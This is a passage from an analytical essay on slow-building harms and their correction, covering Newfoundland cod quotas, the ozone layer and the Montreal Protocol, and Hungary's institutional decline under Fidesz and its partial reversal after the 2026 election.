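| Assessment | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old method | 411 | 0.52 | 790 |
| 2021, new method | 368 | 1.16 | 317 |
| 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 |
| 2025 | 524 | 2.02 | 259 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 |

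(The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as only about 40% higher than the new one, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The limit has fallen with every assessment since the change, partly because the model lowers it when more cod die of natural causes, calculating that the sea can then support a smaller productive stock. The 2024 assessment warned that rising natural mortality would therefore make the same quantity of cod look healthier.

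The case for the new limit is reasonable. The limit accounts for growth and survival as well as breeding, it follows national policy, and a target from the 1980s may be out of reach if the sea has changed. But George Rose, who has studied cod for 40 years, told The Independent that the department had only changed "the goalposts". Regular, who had helped to build the extended model, recommended keeping a limit based on breeding. He found that the new kind of limit varied by about 260,000 tonnes depending on the model's assumptions about natural mortality, while a breeding-based limit varied by 48,000.

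### Fishing again

In June 2024 the fisheries minister ended the moratorium with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. A memo quoted in *Canada’s fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal* (Dean-Simmons, 2024) shows that officials had recommended staying at 13,000 tonnes. National Fisherman reported that political advisers in the minister's office had argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". In that year's assessment, the stock was more likely than not to shrink by 2027 at every catch level considered, including zero.

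In 2025 the government raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) justifies the increase on the grounds that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was healthier "than previously understood". So the quota more than doubled because scientists had changed their view of the stock, although the stock itself had not grown. In June 2026, after scientists estimated a 70% chance that the stock was in the "healthy zone", the quota rose again to 59,000 tonnes.

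Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) objected that the label had changed more than the number of fish. The objection is largely right about the label. The healthy zone begins at twice the limit, which would be about 634,000 tonnes using the limit first calculated in 2023, and the 2026 stock would fall short of that. The charity also denied that there was meaningfully more cod, but the 2026 assessment estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, helped by more capelin and warmer water.

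The estimates of that growth are uncertain, even though northern cod is among the most closely studied fish stocks in the world. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the 2022 spawning stock at 541,000 tonnes. A year later, the department revised the 2022 figure to 284,000 tonnes. For the revision, its scientists dropped the recent data from tagged fish because fishers were returning fewer tags than the larger catches should have produced, and nobody knew why. If the second figure is right, the first was nearly double the actual stock, an error about as large as the one in the 1980s.

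The present quota, about 11% of the estimated spawning stock, leaves more room for such errors. The fishers' union gave a similar figure of 12% in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). If the estimate is again double the true stock, the fleet will take about 22%, roughly what the government meant to take in the 1980s. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, still wanted more caution. It expected total removals to rise by about 55%, to roughly 66,000 tonnes, if boats catch all they are allowed. In the department's closest projection, which assumes removals of 64,000 tonnes, the stock has a 44% chance of shrinking by 2029 and a 5% chance of returning to the critical zone.

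If an estimate of the stock may be double the true figure, an official who wants the fleet to take no more than 20% of the fish has to set the quota at 10% of the estimate. That margin is enough only if the error doesn't grow. When catch rates hide the decline, the error grows as the fish disappear, and a quota that was cautious at first can still lead to collapse. The official therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the fleet's catch rates, and a rule that cuts the quota when that evidence worsens, even if catches are still good.

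## The ozone layer: a delayed harm stopped by a cap on the total

Canada capped its cod catch, but officials based the cap on a stock they could not measure well. To protect the ozone layer, governments also capped a total, the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, which factories could count. The damage to the ozone layer has stopped growing and has slowly begun to reverse.

### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

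Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, one of the General Motors engineers behind leaded petrol, led a team that found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a safer alternative. These gases don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronics.

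Because CFCs are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. Over several years, air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. There the ultraviolet light breaks the CFCs apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

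The reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is worst over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there. Clouds form in this air, and reactions on the cloud particles enable the chlorine to destroy ozone each spring.

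A spray can might have held 100 grams of CFCs. In the late 1980s the world released roughly a million tonnes a year, so one can contributed about a ten-billionth of the yearly total. A refrigerator released nothing until it leaked or somebody scrapped it. The gas from both mixed through the atmosphere, and no doctor could have traced a skin cancer to a particular can or refrigerator. Every can would have met any safety limit set for a single can.

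### From a prediction to a treaty

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, investigated where the gas would end up. In 1974 they predicted in *Nature* that it would destroy ozone, although nobody had yet observed any loss. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, much the same promise that Kehoe had made about leaded petrol. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop.

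The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production dipped, but other uses kept growing, and by the late 1980s production was back to about its old peak. The European Community froze its production capacity in 1980, but its factories were running well below capacity, so they could still make more CFCs every year.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Nobody had predicted such a hole, and Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, call the threat "far worse than forecast".

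Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs and then halve them by the end of the century. When it was signed, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole, but measurements from a research aircraft flying into it that month soon provided strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries, while developing countries had until 2010.

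### Why halving production was not enough

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly for foam, lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere on average. If emissions stop, the share left after t years is e^(−t/50), which is about 37% after fifty years and 10% after 115. CFC-12, the usual gas in refrigerators, lasts about twice as long, so 61% remains after fifty years.

In the stock-and-repair model, a lifetime of fifty years means a recovery rate of about 2% a year. Suppose the air holds as much of a gas as the world emits in fifteen years, as was roughly true of CFC-11 in the late 1980s. Each year 2% of that stock breaks down, which equals 30% of a year's emissions. The other 70% adds to the stock, so governments would have to cut emissions by 70% just to keep the stock from rising.

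| Emissions from now on | Stock after 10 years (now = 100) | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at today's level | 142 | 192 | 247 |
| Halved at once | 112 | 126 | 142 |
| Cut by 70% at once | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped at once | 82 | 61 | 37 |

The cuts that governments agreed to in 1987 correspond at best to the second row, so the stock would have kept growing even if every country had obeyed the original treaty. Under a freeze, the amount of gas in the air would have more than doubled even though emissions were no longer rising.

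The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that emissions fall as soon as production does. Factories had already sealed a great deal of gas inside refrigerators and foam, and these "banks" leak for decades. Solomon and colleagues estimate that they could delay the closing of the hole by up to six years. The committed harm therefore includes damage from gas that has yet to escape as well as from gas already in the air.

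### Counting the gas at the factory

The 1978 American ban covered one use of CFCs and allowed the others to grow. The Montreal Protocol instead limits each country's total production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each gas by how much ozone it can destroy, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11.

Each country could decide which uses to give up first to stay under its cap. Suppose a country consumed 10,000 tonnes a year, of which 6,000 went into spray cans, 2,500 into foam and 1,500 into refrigeration. When its cap fell to 5,000 tonnes, it could end the spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, and still have 1,000 tonnes to spare. Officials did not have to work out whether one more refrigerator was acceptable, because once consumption reached the cap, any growth in refrigeration required a cut in some other use.

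Nobody can measure how much gas escapes from hundreds of millions of appliances, but a manufacturer knows how much it sells. Counting the gas at the factory also dealt with the delay, because each tonne used up part of the cumulative budget when it was made, perhaps thirty years before it reached the air. The Dutch nitrogen programme did the reverse, allotting room for new deposition before existing deposition had fallen.

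### The world avoided

Modellers estimate what the treaty achieved by simulating an atmosphere without it. In a 2009 study, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues let production of ozone-destroying gases grow by 3% a year. Their simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics persisted until the early 2050s and then almost vanished within about five years, so the model had something like a tipping level that would not have been visible in the first decades of data.

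Growth of 3% a year multiplies production tenfold in 78 years, and people would surely have stepped in before 2065, so the figures overstate what the treaty itself prevented. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues published a simulation of a shorter period, which relies less on the assumption of unchecked growth. They calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

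The recovery is hard to see in the size of the hole from one year to the next. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026 the average extent was a third larger, at 25 million square kilometres, and NOAA ranked the hole seventh-largest in 48 years. The difference was due to weather, specifically an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

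Better evidence comes from measurements of the gases that destroy ozone and from where and when ozone is increasing. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues compared the heights and months of ozone increases with the pattern that models predict when chlorine declines. In 2025 they reported that the two matched, with 95% confidence that the match was not due to natural variation.

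The 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the next full report is due at the end of 2026, and its executive summary is already out. In November 2026 NOAA still expected the layer to recover later this century.

### Factories that nobody had reported

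By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. The rise was easy to miss because the concentration in the air was still falling, though only about half as fast as before.

If 2% of the stock breaks down each year but the stock falls by only 1%, new emissions must have replaced the other 1%. Solomon and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 15,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, which was too much for old refrigerators and foam to explain. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had already found foam makers using the gas. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions were back near their earlier level by 2019.

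The latency was about seven years, so the extra emissions came to roughly 100,000 tonnes, less than a third of one year's global emissions in the late 1980s. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019) found little effect on ozone up to that point. If emissions had continued at 67,000 tonnes a year, they would have delayed the recovery by well over a decade. However, air measurements detect only the gas that has already leaked, and if manufacturers sealed most of the illegal gas into foam, buildings will go on releasing it for decades.

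The treaty's compliance system, which relies on countries to report their own breaches, missed this one, and scientists outside the system caught it.

### Gases that the cap leaves out

The treaty's cap exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimated that 3.6% typically leaks, about seven times as much, and found that feedstock production had grown. If leaks continue at that rate, they could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

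The cap never covered some other sources of ozone loss. Chinese emissions of dichloromethane, an industrial chemical that breaks down fairly quickly in the air, rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* (2021) estimated that global emissions at the 2019 level could delay the ozone layer's recovery over Antarctica by around five years. Rockets damage ozone too. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) modelled a scenario in which rapid growth in launches reduces the world's ozone outside the polar regions by 0.29%, about as much as the layer has been regaining per decade.

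These delays can't be added together, because the studies cover different regions and use different baselines. But the feedstock exemption has the same weakness as the fixed 1 mol limit that Petersen proposed for Dutch nitrogen deposits, because neither limits the total it allows.

### Why this harm was reversible

People usually credit the treaty's success to a handful of favourable conditions, and the earlier cases help to test them.

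A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, which made the cap easy to enforce once governments wanted it. But having few producers doesn't make governments want a cap. Tetraethyl lead also came from very few companies, and that concentration helped the industry control the research.

Substitutes mattered, though many came after the decision. Spray cans could use other propellants in the 1970s, but in 1987 there was no ready replacement for CFCs in most refrigerators. DuPont had looked for one and shelved the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. Once companies expected a shrinking cap, they had a reason to finish developing substitutes. Some of these, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports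 that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

The stock of CFCs in the air was unusually easy to measure. CFCs spread evenly, so a few good stations can estimate the world total, whereas cod are harder to count because they gather in shoals. The main CFCs also have no significant natural source, so nobody could mistake widespread CFC-11 for a natural level, as Kehoe could with lead. Measuring the total depends on keeping the stations open, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the parties to the treaty discussed building more stations but could not agree on a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

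The ozone hole alarmed the public, but it explains less of the early action against CFCs than people often suppose. Several countries had banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the hole, and negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before scientists had settled the hole's cause. The hole probably did more to speed up the later cuts.

The ability to change the treaty seems to have been essential, because under the 1987 cuts alone the stock of ozone-depleting gases in the atmosphere would have kept rising. The parties can tighten limits on gases the treaty already controls through a vote that binds every member, without waiting for each parliament to ratify the change. Funding helped keep poorer countries in the treaty. At their 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

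### How much was luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the world had narrowly avoided much greater ozone loss. Chemists could have built the industry on bromine instead of chlorine, and bromine destroys far more ozone atom for atom. Crutzen thought a hole would then have opened everywhere, in all seasons, probably by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

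Other parts of the ozone story were lucky as well. Lovelock built his detector for other purposes, nobody had asked Molina and Rowland to check the safety of spray cans, and the British kept measuring ozone at Halley Bay for almost three decades before the record showed anything alarming. Governments can't take credit for much of the work of detecting the problem. The correction owed more to design, particularly the cap and the rule for tightening it.

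The ozone case gives an idea of how slow a correction can be even when most things go right, though its many advantages may limit what it teaches about harder cases. Thirteen years passed between the prediction and the treaty, and another nine before industrial countries stopped making CFCs. If Antarctic ozone recovers in 2066, that will be 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

Nitrous oxide, now the most significant ozone-depleting emission, is a harder case. Solomon and colleagues report that its emissions are accelerating. Scientists can measure it in the air, and the parties could add it to the treaty as they added HFCs. But about two-thirds of human emissions come from agriculture, which involves millions of farmers rather than a few chemical companies, and there is no replacement gas to sell them. Governments have been unwilling to act, partly because some people fear higher food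 prices. Solomon and colleagues think farmers could cut emissions cheaply by using nitrogen more efficiently, but the treaty still sets no limit on nitrous oxide.

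## Hungary: legal changes that each looked ordinary

Dutch judges stopped the nitrogen permits, and governments meeting under the Montreal Protocol voted to end CFC production. In Hungary after 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, damaged the institutions that make such corrections, including the courts, the press and the rules for voting a government out. It did this by passing laws, and for most of the changes it could point to a similar rule in a country widely considered democratic.

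Fidesz came to power in a free and fair election in spring 2010. It won 53% of the party-list vote, which gave it 68% of the seats (Scheppele 2013). Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum.

### Six changes and their precedents

Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011 with only the governing parties' votes. Its defenders said that Hungary was the last country in the region with a communist-era constitution, and that Poland had replaced its own in 1997. The Hungarian text dated from 1949, but reformers had rewritten most of it in 1989. To stop one party from writing a constitution alone, an earlier parliament had required four-fifths of members to approve the drafting procedure. Fidesz repealed that requirement with a two-thirds vote. The new constitution also left many subjects to "cardinal laws",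 which only a two-thirds majority can change. France and Spain have similar "organic laws", but an absolute majority can amend them.

Before 2010, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated judges to the Constitutional Court, so a government needed some opposition support. Fidesz changed the committee to match each party's share of seats in parliament, which let it choose judges alone. It then raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and stopped the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws while public debt is above half of GDP. Germany's parliament, like Hungary's, elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, but no German party has that many seats, so the main parties have to agree on candidates.

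In January 2012 the retirement age for ordinary judges in Hungary fell from 70 to 62. The government said it wanted the same age for everyone in public service and more openings for younger lawyers. A 2011 ruling offered a respectable precedent: the EU's Court of Justice had accepted that the German state of Hesse could retire prosecutors at 65 to make room for younger colleagues. But in Hungary the president of a new National Judicial Office, elected by parliament for nine years, had a large say in who replaced the retired judges.

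A new electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and replaced two rounds of voting in the constituencies with one, as in Britain. The governing majority drew the boundaries. The old system had compensated parties for votes cast for losing candidates, and the new one also gave winning parties credit for their surplus votes. If a candidate wins by 30,000 votes to 20,000, the candidate's party gets another 9,999 votes on its national list. In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the list vote and 133 seats, exactly the number it needed for a two-thirds majority.

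Parliament also filled all five seats on a new media council with Fidesz nominees, elected for nine years. The council licensed broadcasters and could also fine newspapers and websites. The government defended its media laws with a list of similar rules in about twenty European countries. Researchers at the Central European University in Budapest asked experts from those countries to check the list, and reported in 2012 that many of the comparisons were incomplete or wrong.

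To control public money, Fidesz put a debt limit of half of GDP into the constitution. Poland's constitution also limits debt, and Germany's limits borrowing. Unlike those countries, Hungary gives an appointed council a veto over the budget. This Budget Council has three members, who serve terms of six or twelve years. If parliament has not passed a budget by 31 March, the president may dissolve parliament. A later government could therefore fall because officials appointed by its opponents had rejected its budget.

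### The Frankenstate

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American constitutional scholar, called the result a "Frankenstate" because, like Frankenstein's monster, it is made of parts that are normal in themselves but monstrous in combination. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) she argued that "checklists of democracy are helpless" against such a government. A reviewer using a checklist would find that Hungary has a constitutional court, a media regulator and regular elections, and would mark each item as present.

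Her argument is strongest on how the rules interact. An electoral system that exaggerates majorities does less harm if an independent court can review the laws the majority passes. A court chosen by parliament does less harm if no party can fill it alone, and nine-year terms do less harm if the opposition has a share of the appointments. Abroad, each rule came with a safeguard of this kind, but in Hungary another of the changes had usually weakened it.

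The harm of each Hungarian law depended on the others, unlike the effects of the outfalls around the lake, which just added up. This would make a cumulative budget for legal changes hard to keep. Nobody can put a figure on the harm of a nine-year term without knowing who makes the appointment, and a later law can change that.

Scheppele thought constitutional advisers were partly to blame. In *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, she complained that they pay only lip service to the idea that each constitution must fit its own time and place.

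The political scientist Francis Fukuyama put less weight on the rules themselves. *Do Institutions Really Matter* (2012), published in The American Interest, questioned how much formal institutions matter. After critics objected, he replied in the same magazine with *What's Wrong with Hungary* (2012), arguing that the trouble lay in how the government was using its powers and blaming the return of an old political culture. If he was right, a reviewer could have studied all the laws together and still missed the problem. But he made an exception for the National Judicial Office, which he thought did weaken the courts.

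The government's simpler answer was that Hungarians kept voting for it. Fidesz won 45% of the list vote in 2014, 49% in 2018 and 54% in 2022, each time far ahead of any rival, and it would probably have governed under most electoral systems. Its mandates were real, but they can't fully vindicate the rules under which it won them. It is less clear that Fidesz would have kept the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution under a different system. In 2014 it reached two-thirds without a seat to spare, and it lost that majority in a by-election in February 2015. International observers also found in 2014 that biased media coverage and the campaign rules had given Fidesz an undue advantage.

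### Ten months was too slow

The European Commission enforces EU law and can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking a particular rule. EU law hardly regulates how a country draws its constituencies or appoints constitutional judges, so the Commission looked for parts of the system that EU law did cover. It challenged the judges' retirement as age discrimination, under a directive that protects workers in general, and the case did not address the independence of the courts.

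Dutch officials have to assess a farm in combination with every other source of nitrogen, but the EU had no such test for the combined effect of constitutional changes. The closest equivalent was Article 7 of the EU treaty, under which governments can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the union's values. All the other governments must first agree that the breach exists. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018, but it never reached that stage.

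The retirement case went about as well as such a case can. Under a law that took effect on 1 January 2012, judges who were already 62 had to leave by the end of June, and those who turned 62 during the year had to leave by the end of December. The law affected over 200 judges, perhaps a tenth of the total, many of them in senior posts. Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the rule in July, and the EU's Court of Justice found it discriminatory in November. The EU court objected to how abrupt the change was and noted that the government was raising the general pension age at the same time.

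By then many of the judges had gone and others held their posts. In March 2013 parliament passed a new law to lower the retirement age gradually to 65. It let the judges return, but those who had led a court could regain that position only if it was still vacant. Judges could instead take a year's salary, and most did not go back. The government kept most of the new court leaders even though the Commission had won its case.

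The latency was ten months until the ruling and almost fifteen until the remedy, while the harm took about six. Other European rulings came much later:

| Measure | Took effect | European ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges retire at 62 | January 2012 | November 2012 | 10 months |
| András Baka loses his post as head of the Supreme Court | January 2012 | June 2016 | about 4½ years |
| The critical radio station Klubrádió loses its frequency | February 2021 | February 2026 | 5 years |
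| Law restricts the portrayal of homosexuality to minors | July 2021 | April 2026 | almost 5 years |

Baka had criticised the judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression, but he did not get the post back.

The last of these judgments came closest to considering legal changes together. According to Wahl (2026), the Court of Justice found for the first time in *Hungary* that a law breached the EU's founding values themselves, and it described the provisions as "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures". But the provisions all belonged to a single act of parliament, and the government responsible had lost an election nine days before the judgment.

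### Conditions on the money

The EU eventually put stronger pressure on Hungary by withholding money. In December 2022 its member governments suspended about €6.3 billion in EU funds for Hungary under a new regulation that protects the EU budget, and other conditions blocked several billion more. A funding condition can cover dozens of reforms at once, and the government has to make them before it receives the money.

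In 2023 Orbán's government gave the National Judicial Council, a body whose members are nearly all judges elected by other judges, a binding say in many appointments. The Commission accepted the reform and released about €10 billion that December (Telex, *European Commission releases €10 billion for Hungary*, 2023), but the original €6.3 billion stayed frozen. The payment came while the EU needed Orbán's cooperation over Ukraine, and the European Parliament challenged it in court.

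The reform turned out to be more than a formality. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) records that the council blocked several decisions by the head of the National Judicial Office in 2025. In February 2026 it challenged an emergency decree that ordered courts to drop pending cases about a levy, and in May the Constitutional Court annulled that part of the decree. (The Constitutional Court ruled less than a month after Orbán lost the election, which may or may not be a coincidence.)

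But the pressure did not reach most of the system. The government kept ruling by emergency decree, and in 2023 it set up a Sovereignty Protection Office with wide powers to investigate organisations it suspected of serving foreign interests. The share of Hungarians who considered their courts fairly or very independent fell from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2026.

The frozen money may also have hurt Orbán with voters, since the economy had barely grown for three years, but there is no good way to separate its effect from other causes. Orbán thought that reports about the wealth of businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed to his defeat, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026).

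### Scoring the decline

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index. Hungary's score fell from about 0.69 in 2010 to 0.37 in 2020, and then slightly further. V-Dem recalculates its scores every year, so the exact figures change. It classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onwards, making Hungary the first EU member to get that label.

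Many of V-Dem's questions, such as how far the highest court gives in to the government, have no answer that a researcher could look up. For these, V-Dem generally tries to find at least five experts on the country, who each pick a level on a scale, often from 0 to 4. Because one expert's 2 may be another's 3, V-Dem also asks experts to rate descriptions of invented countries, and asks some of them to rate several real ones. A statistical model uses the cases that several experts rated to estimate how strict and reliable each expert is, and produces a score with a margin of error.

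V-Dem then combines the answers into two parts. E is the quality of elections, rescaled, and L covers civil liberties and the courts' and parliament's checks on the government:

index = 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL

A country with perfect elections and no checks would score 0.25, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. The formula therefore partly answers Scheppele's complaint about checklists. But the experts still answer questions about one institution at a time, and the only interaction the formula can capture is the one between E and L.

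Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024) that such scores may exaggerate the decline of democracy worldwide. They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become stricter as news coverage of backsliding grew. Researchers from V-Dem replied that they found no good evidence of this, and that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that election results don't capture.

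The dispute is mainly about the world average, so it casts little doubt on Hungary's decline. The laws are public, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank with little reason to share the Commission's outlook, points out that Hungary also scores far below the Czech Republic on Freedom House's ratings, the World Bank's governance indicators and Cato's own index. These measures are not fully independent, since they all draw on expert opinion. But counting how often governments lost elections would have shown nothing unusual in Hungary for most of the 2010s, because popular governments get re-elected too.

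The size of the decline is more open to doubt, and so is V-Dem's description of Hungary as an autocracy. In April 2026 Hungary's leader lost an election and quickly conceded.

### The election of 2026

The winner was Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had taken over a tiny party called Tisza two years earlier. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reported from a nearly complete count that Tisza won 53% of the vote and Fidesz 38%, on a record turnout of 79%. The final result gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz 52. Fidesz kept 10 of the 87 constituencies it had won in 2022.

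Scheppele overstated the case in 2013 when she wrote that governments of this type leave challengers "hopeless odds". The electoral system rewards whichever party is ahead, and in 2026 that was the opposition party, Tisza. Tisza would have had a two-thirds majority even without Fidesz's rule about surplus votes, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

But the size of the victory mattered a great deal. With a lead of five points instead of fifteen, Magyar might well have governed with only a simple majority. The cardinal laws would have stayed in force, and the president and constitutional judges whom Fidesz had chosen would have stayed in office. Poland has been in roughly that position since 2023, when the governing party lost an election but its ally kept the presidency and the power to veto laws.

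Magyar's government has used its two-thirds majority quickly. It let the state of emergency expire in May, abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office and amended the media law. It also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Bayer (2026) explains in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the limit counts past terms, so Orbán can't return to the job.

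The largest step was the 17th amendment to the constitution, which parliament passed in July by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the vote. It does several things:

- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected.
- It brought back an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them on 1 September.
- It restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and its right to elect its own president.
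- It reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority.

In August parliament elected Baka, by then 73, as president. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) notes that he was the only candidate.

In October EU member governments responded by releasing €4.2 billion of the €6.3 billion frozen in 2022, after Hungary had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Part of the rest had expired during the dispute. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for up to €10 billion more, the exception being a report on tax rules (The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, 2026). Other repairs had hardly begun in July, when the Commission found no progress on how lower courts allocate cases or how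 the state distributes its advertising, and still no solid record of prosecuting high-level corruption.

### Repair with the same tools

Some of these repairs look uncomfortably like the changes that did the damage. Fidesz used an age limit to remove judges in 2012, and Tisza did the same in 2026, when the judges left only seven weeks after the vote. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank, objected that the EU had never asked for the president or the judges to be removed, and that the amendment weakened institutions that could resist Brussels. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) supported the removals but called them "perilous".

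Fidesz challenged the amendment in the Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaints in August, saying it had no power to decide them (Novinky, *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany*, 2026). In 2013, Fidesz had itself barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

One can reasonably defend what Tisza did. The limit of 70 had existed before, and a president and judges chosen by one party could have blocked the repair of everything else. The amendment also returned powers to the court, which Fidesz had never done. But any government that believes its predecessor captured the state can use the same defence, and in 2010 Fidesz believed something like that about the Socialists.

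A better test is whether the restored institutions ever stop the people who restored them, and the first sign is encouraging. On 3 December, Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Court had struck down the government's law on state assets because it favoured private investors. Baka, whom Tisza had nominated, had asked the court to review the law.

### How often decline reverses

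Hungary's turnaround is less unusual than it seemed in April. In "When autocratization is reversed" (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues examined periods of democratic decline since 1900 and found that 52% became "U-turns", in which recovery closely follows decline. Over the last thirty years the share was 73%. About 90% of the U-turns restored democracy to its earlier level or higher, so over the whole period a little under half of all declines (0.52 × 0.90 ≈ 47%) ended in full recovery.

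In "The Myth of Democratic Resilience" (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr followed recent democratic recoveries for longer and found that most did not last. Many of the countries were declining again within a few years.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a country falls from 0.7 to 0.4 on V-Dem's index, climbs back to 0.7 and then slips to 0.5 five years later. Nord and colleagues would count it as a restored democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues would count it as a failed one. The survivability criterion calls for the longer view, because people whose recovery lasts only until the next election have not really carried on. Both studies rely on V-Dem's scores, and the older cases include coups and wars, which may be a poor guide to a country where legal changes did the damage.

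### When the damage is to the means of correction

In Hungary the damage itself lowered the recovery rate, which the stock-and-repair model had treated as separate from the damage. Each independent judge who left made the next law a little easier to pass unchallenged, and as critical broadcasting shrank, fewer people heard about such laws. Such a process can have a tipping level, and nobody could have said in 2015 or 2020 whether Hungary had crossed it.

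Elections in Hungary were unfair in many ways, but a large enough majority could still win one, mainly because Fidesz never took control of the vote count. Outside checks helped by keeping a public record of the changes and by making some of them expensive. They did not remove the government, and they mostly corrected individual rules after those rules had already had their effect.

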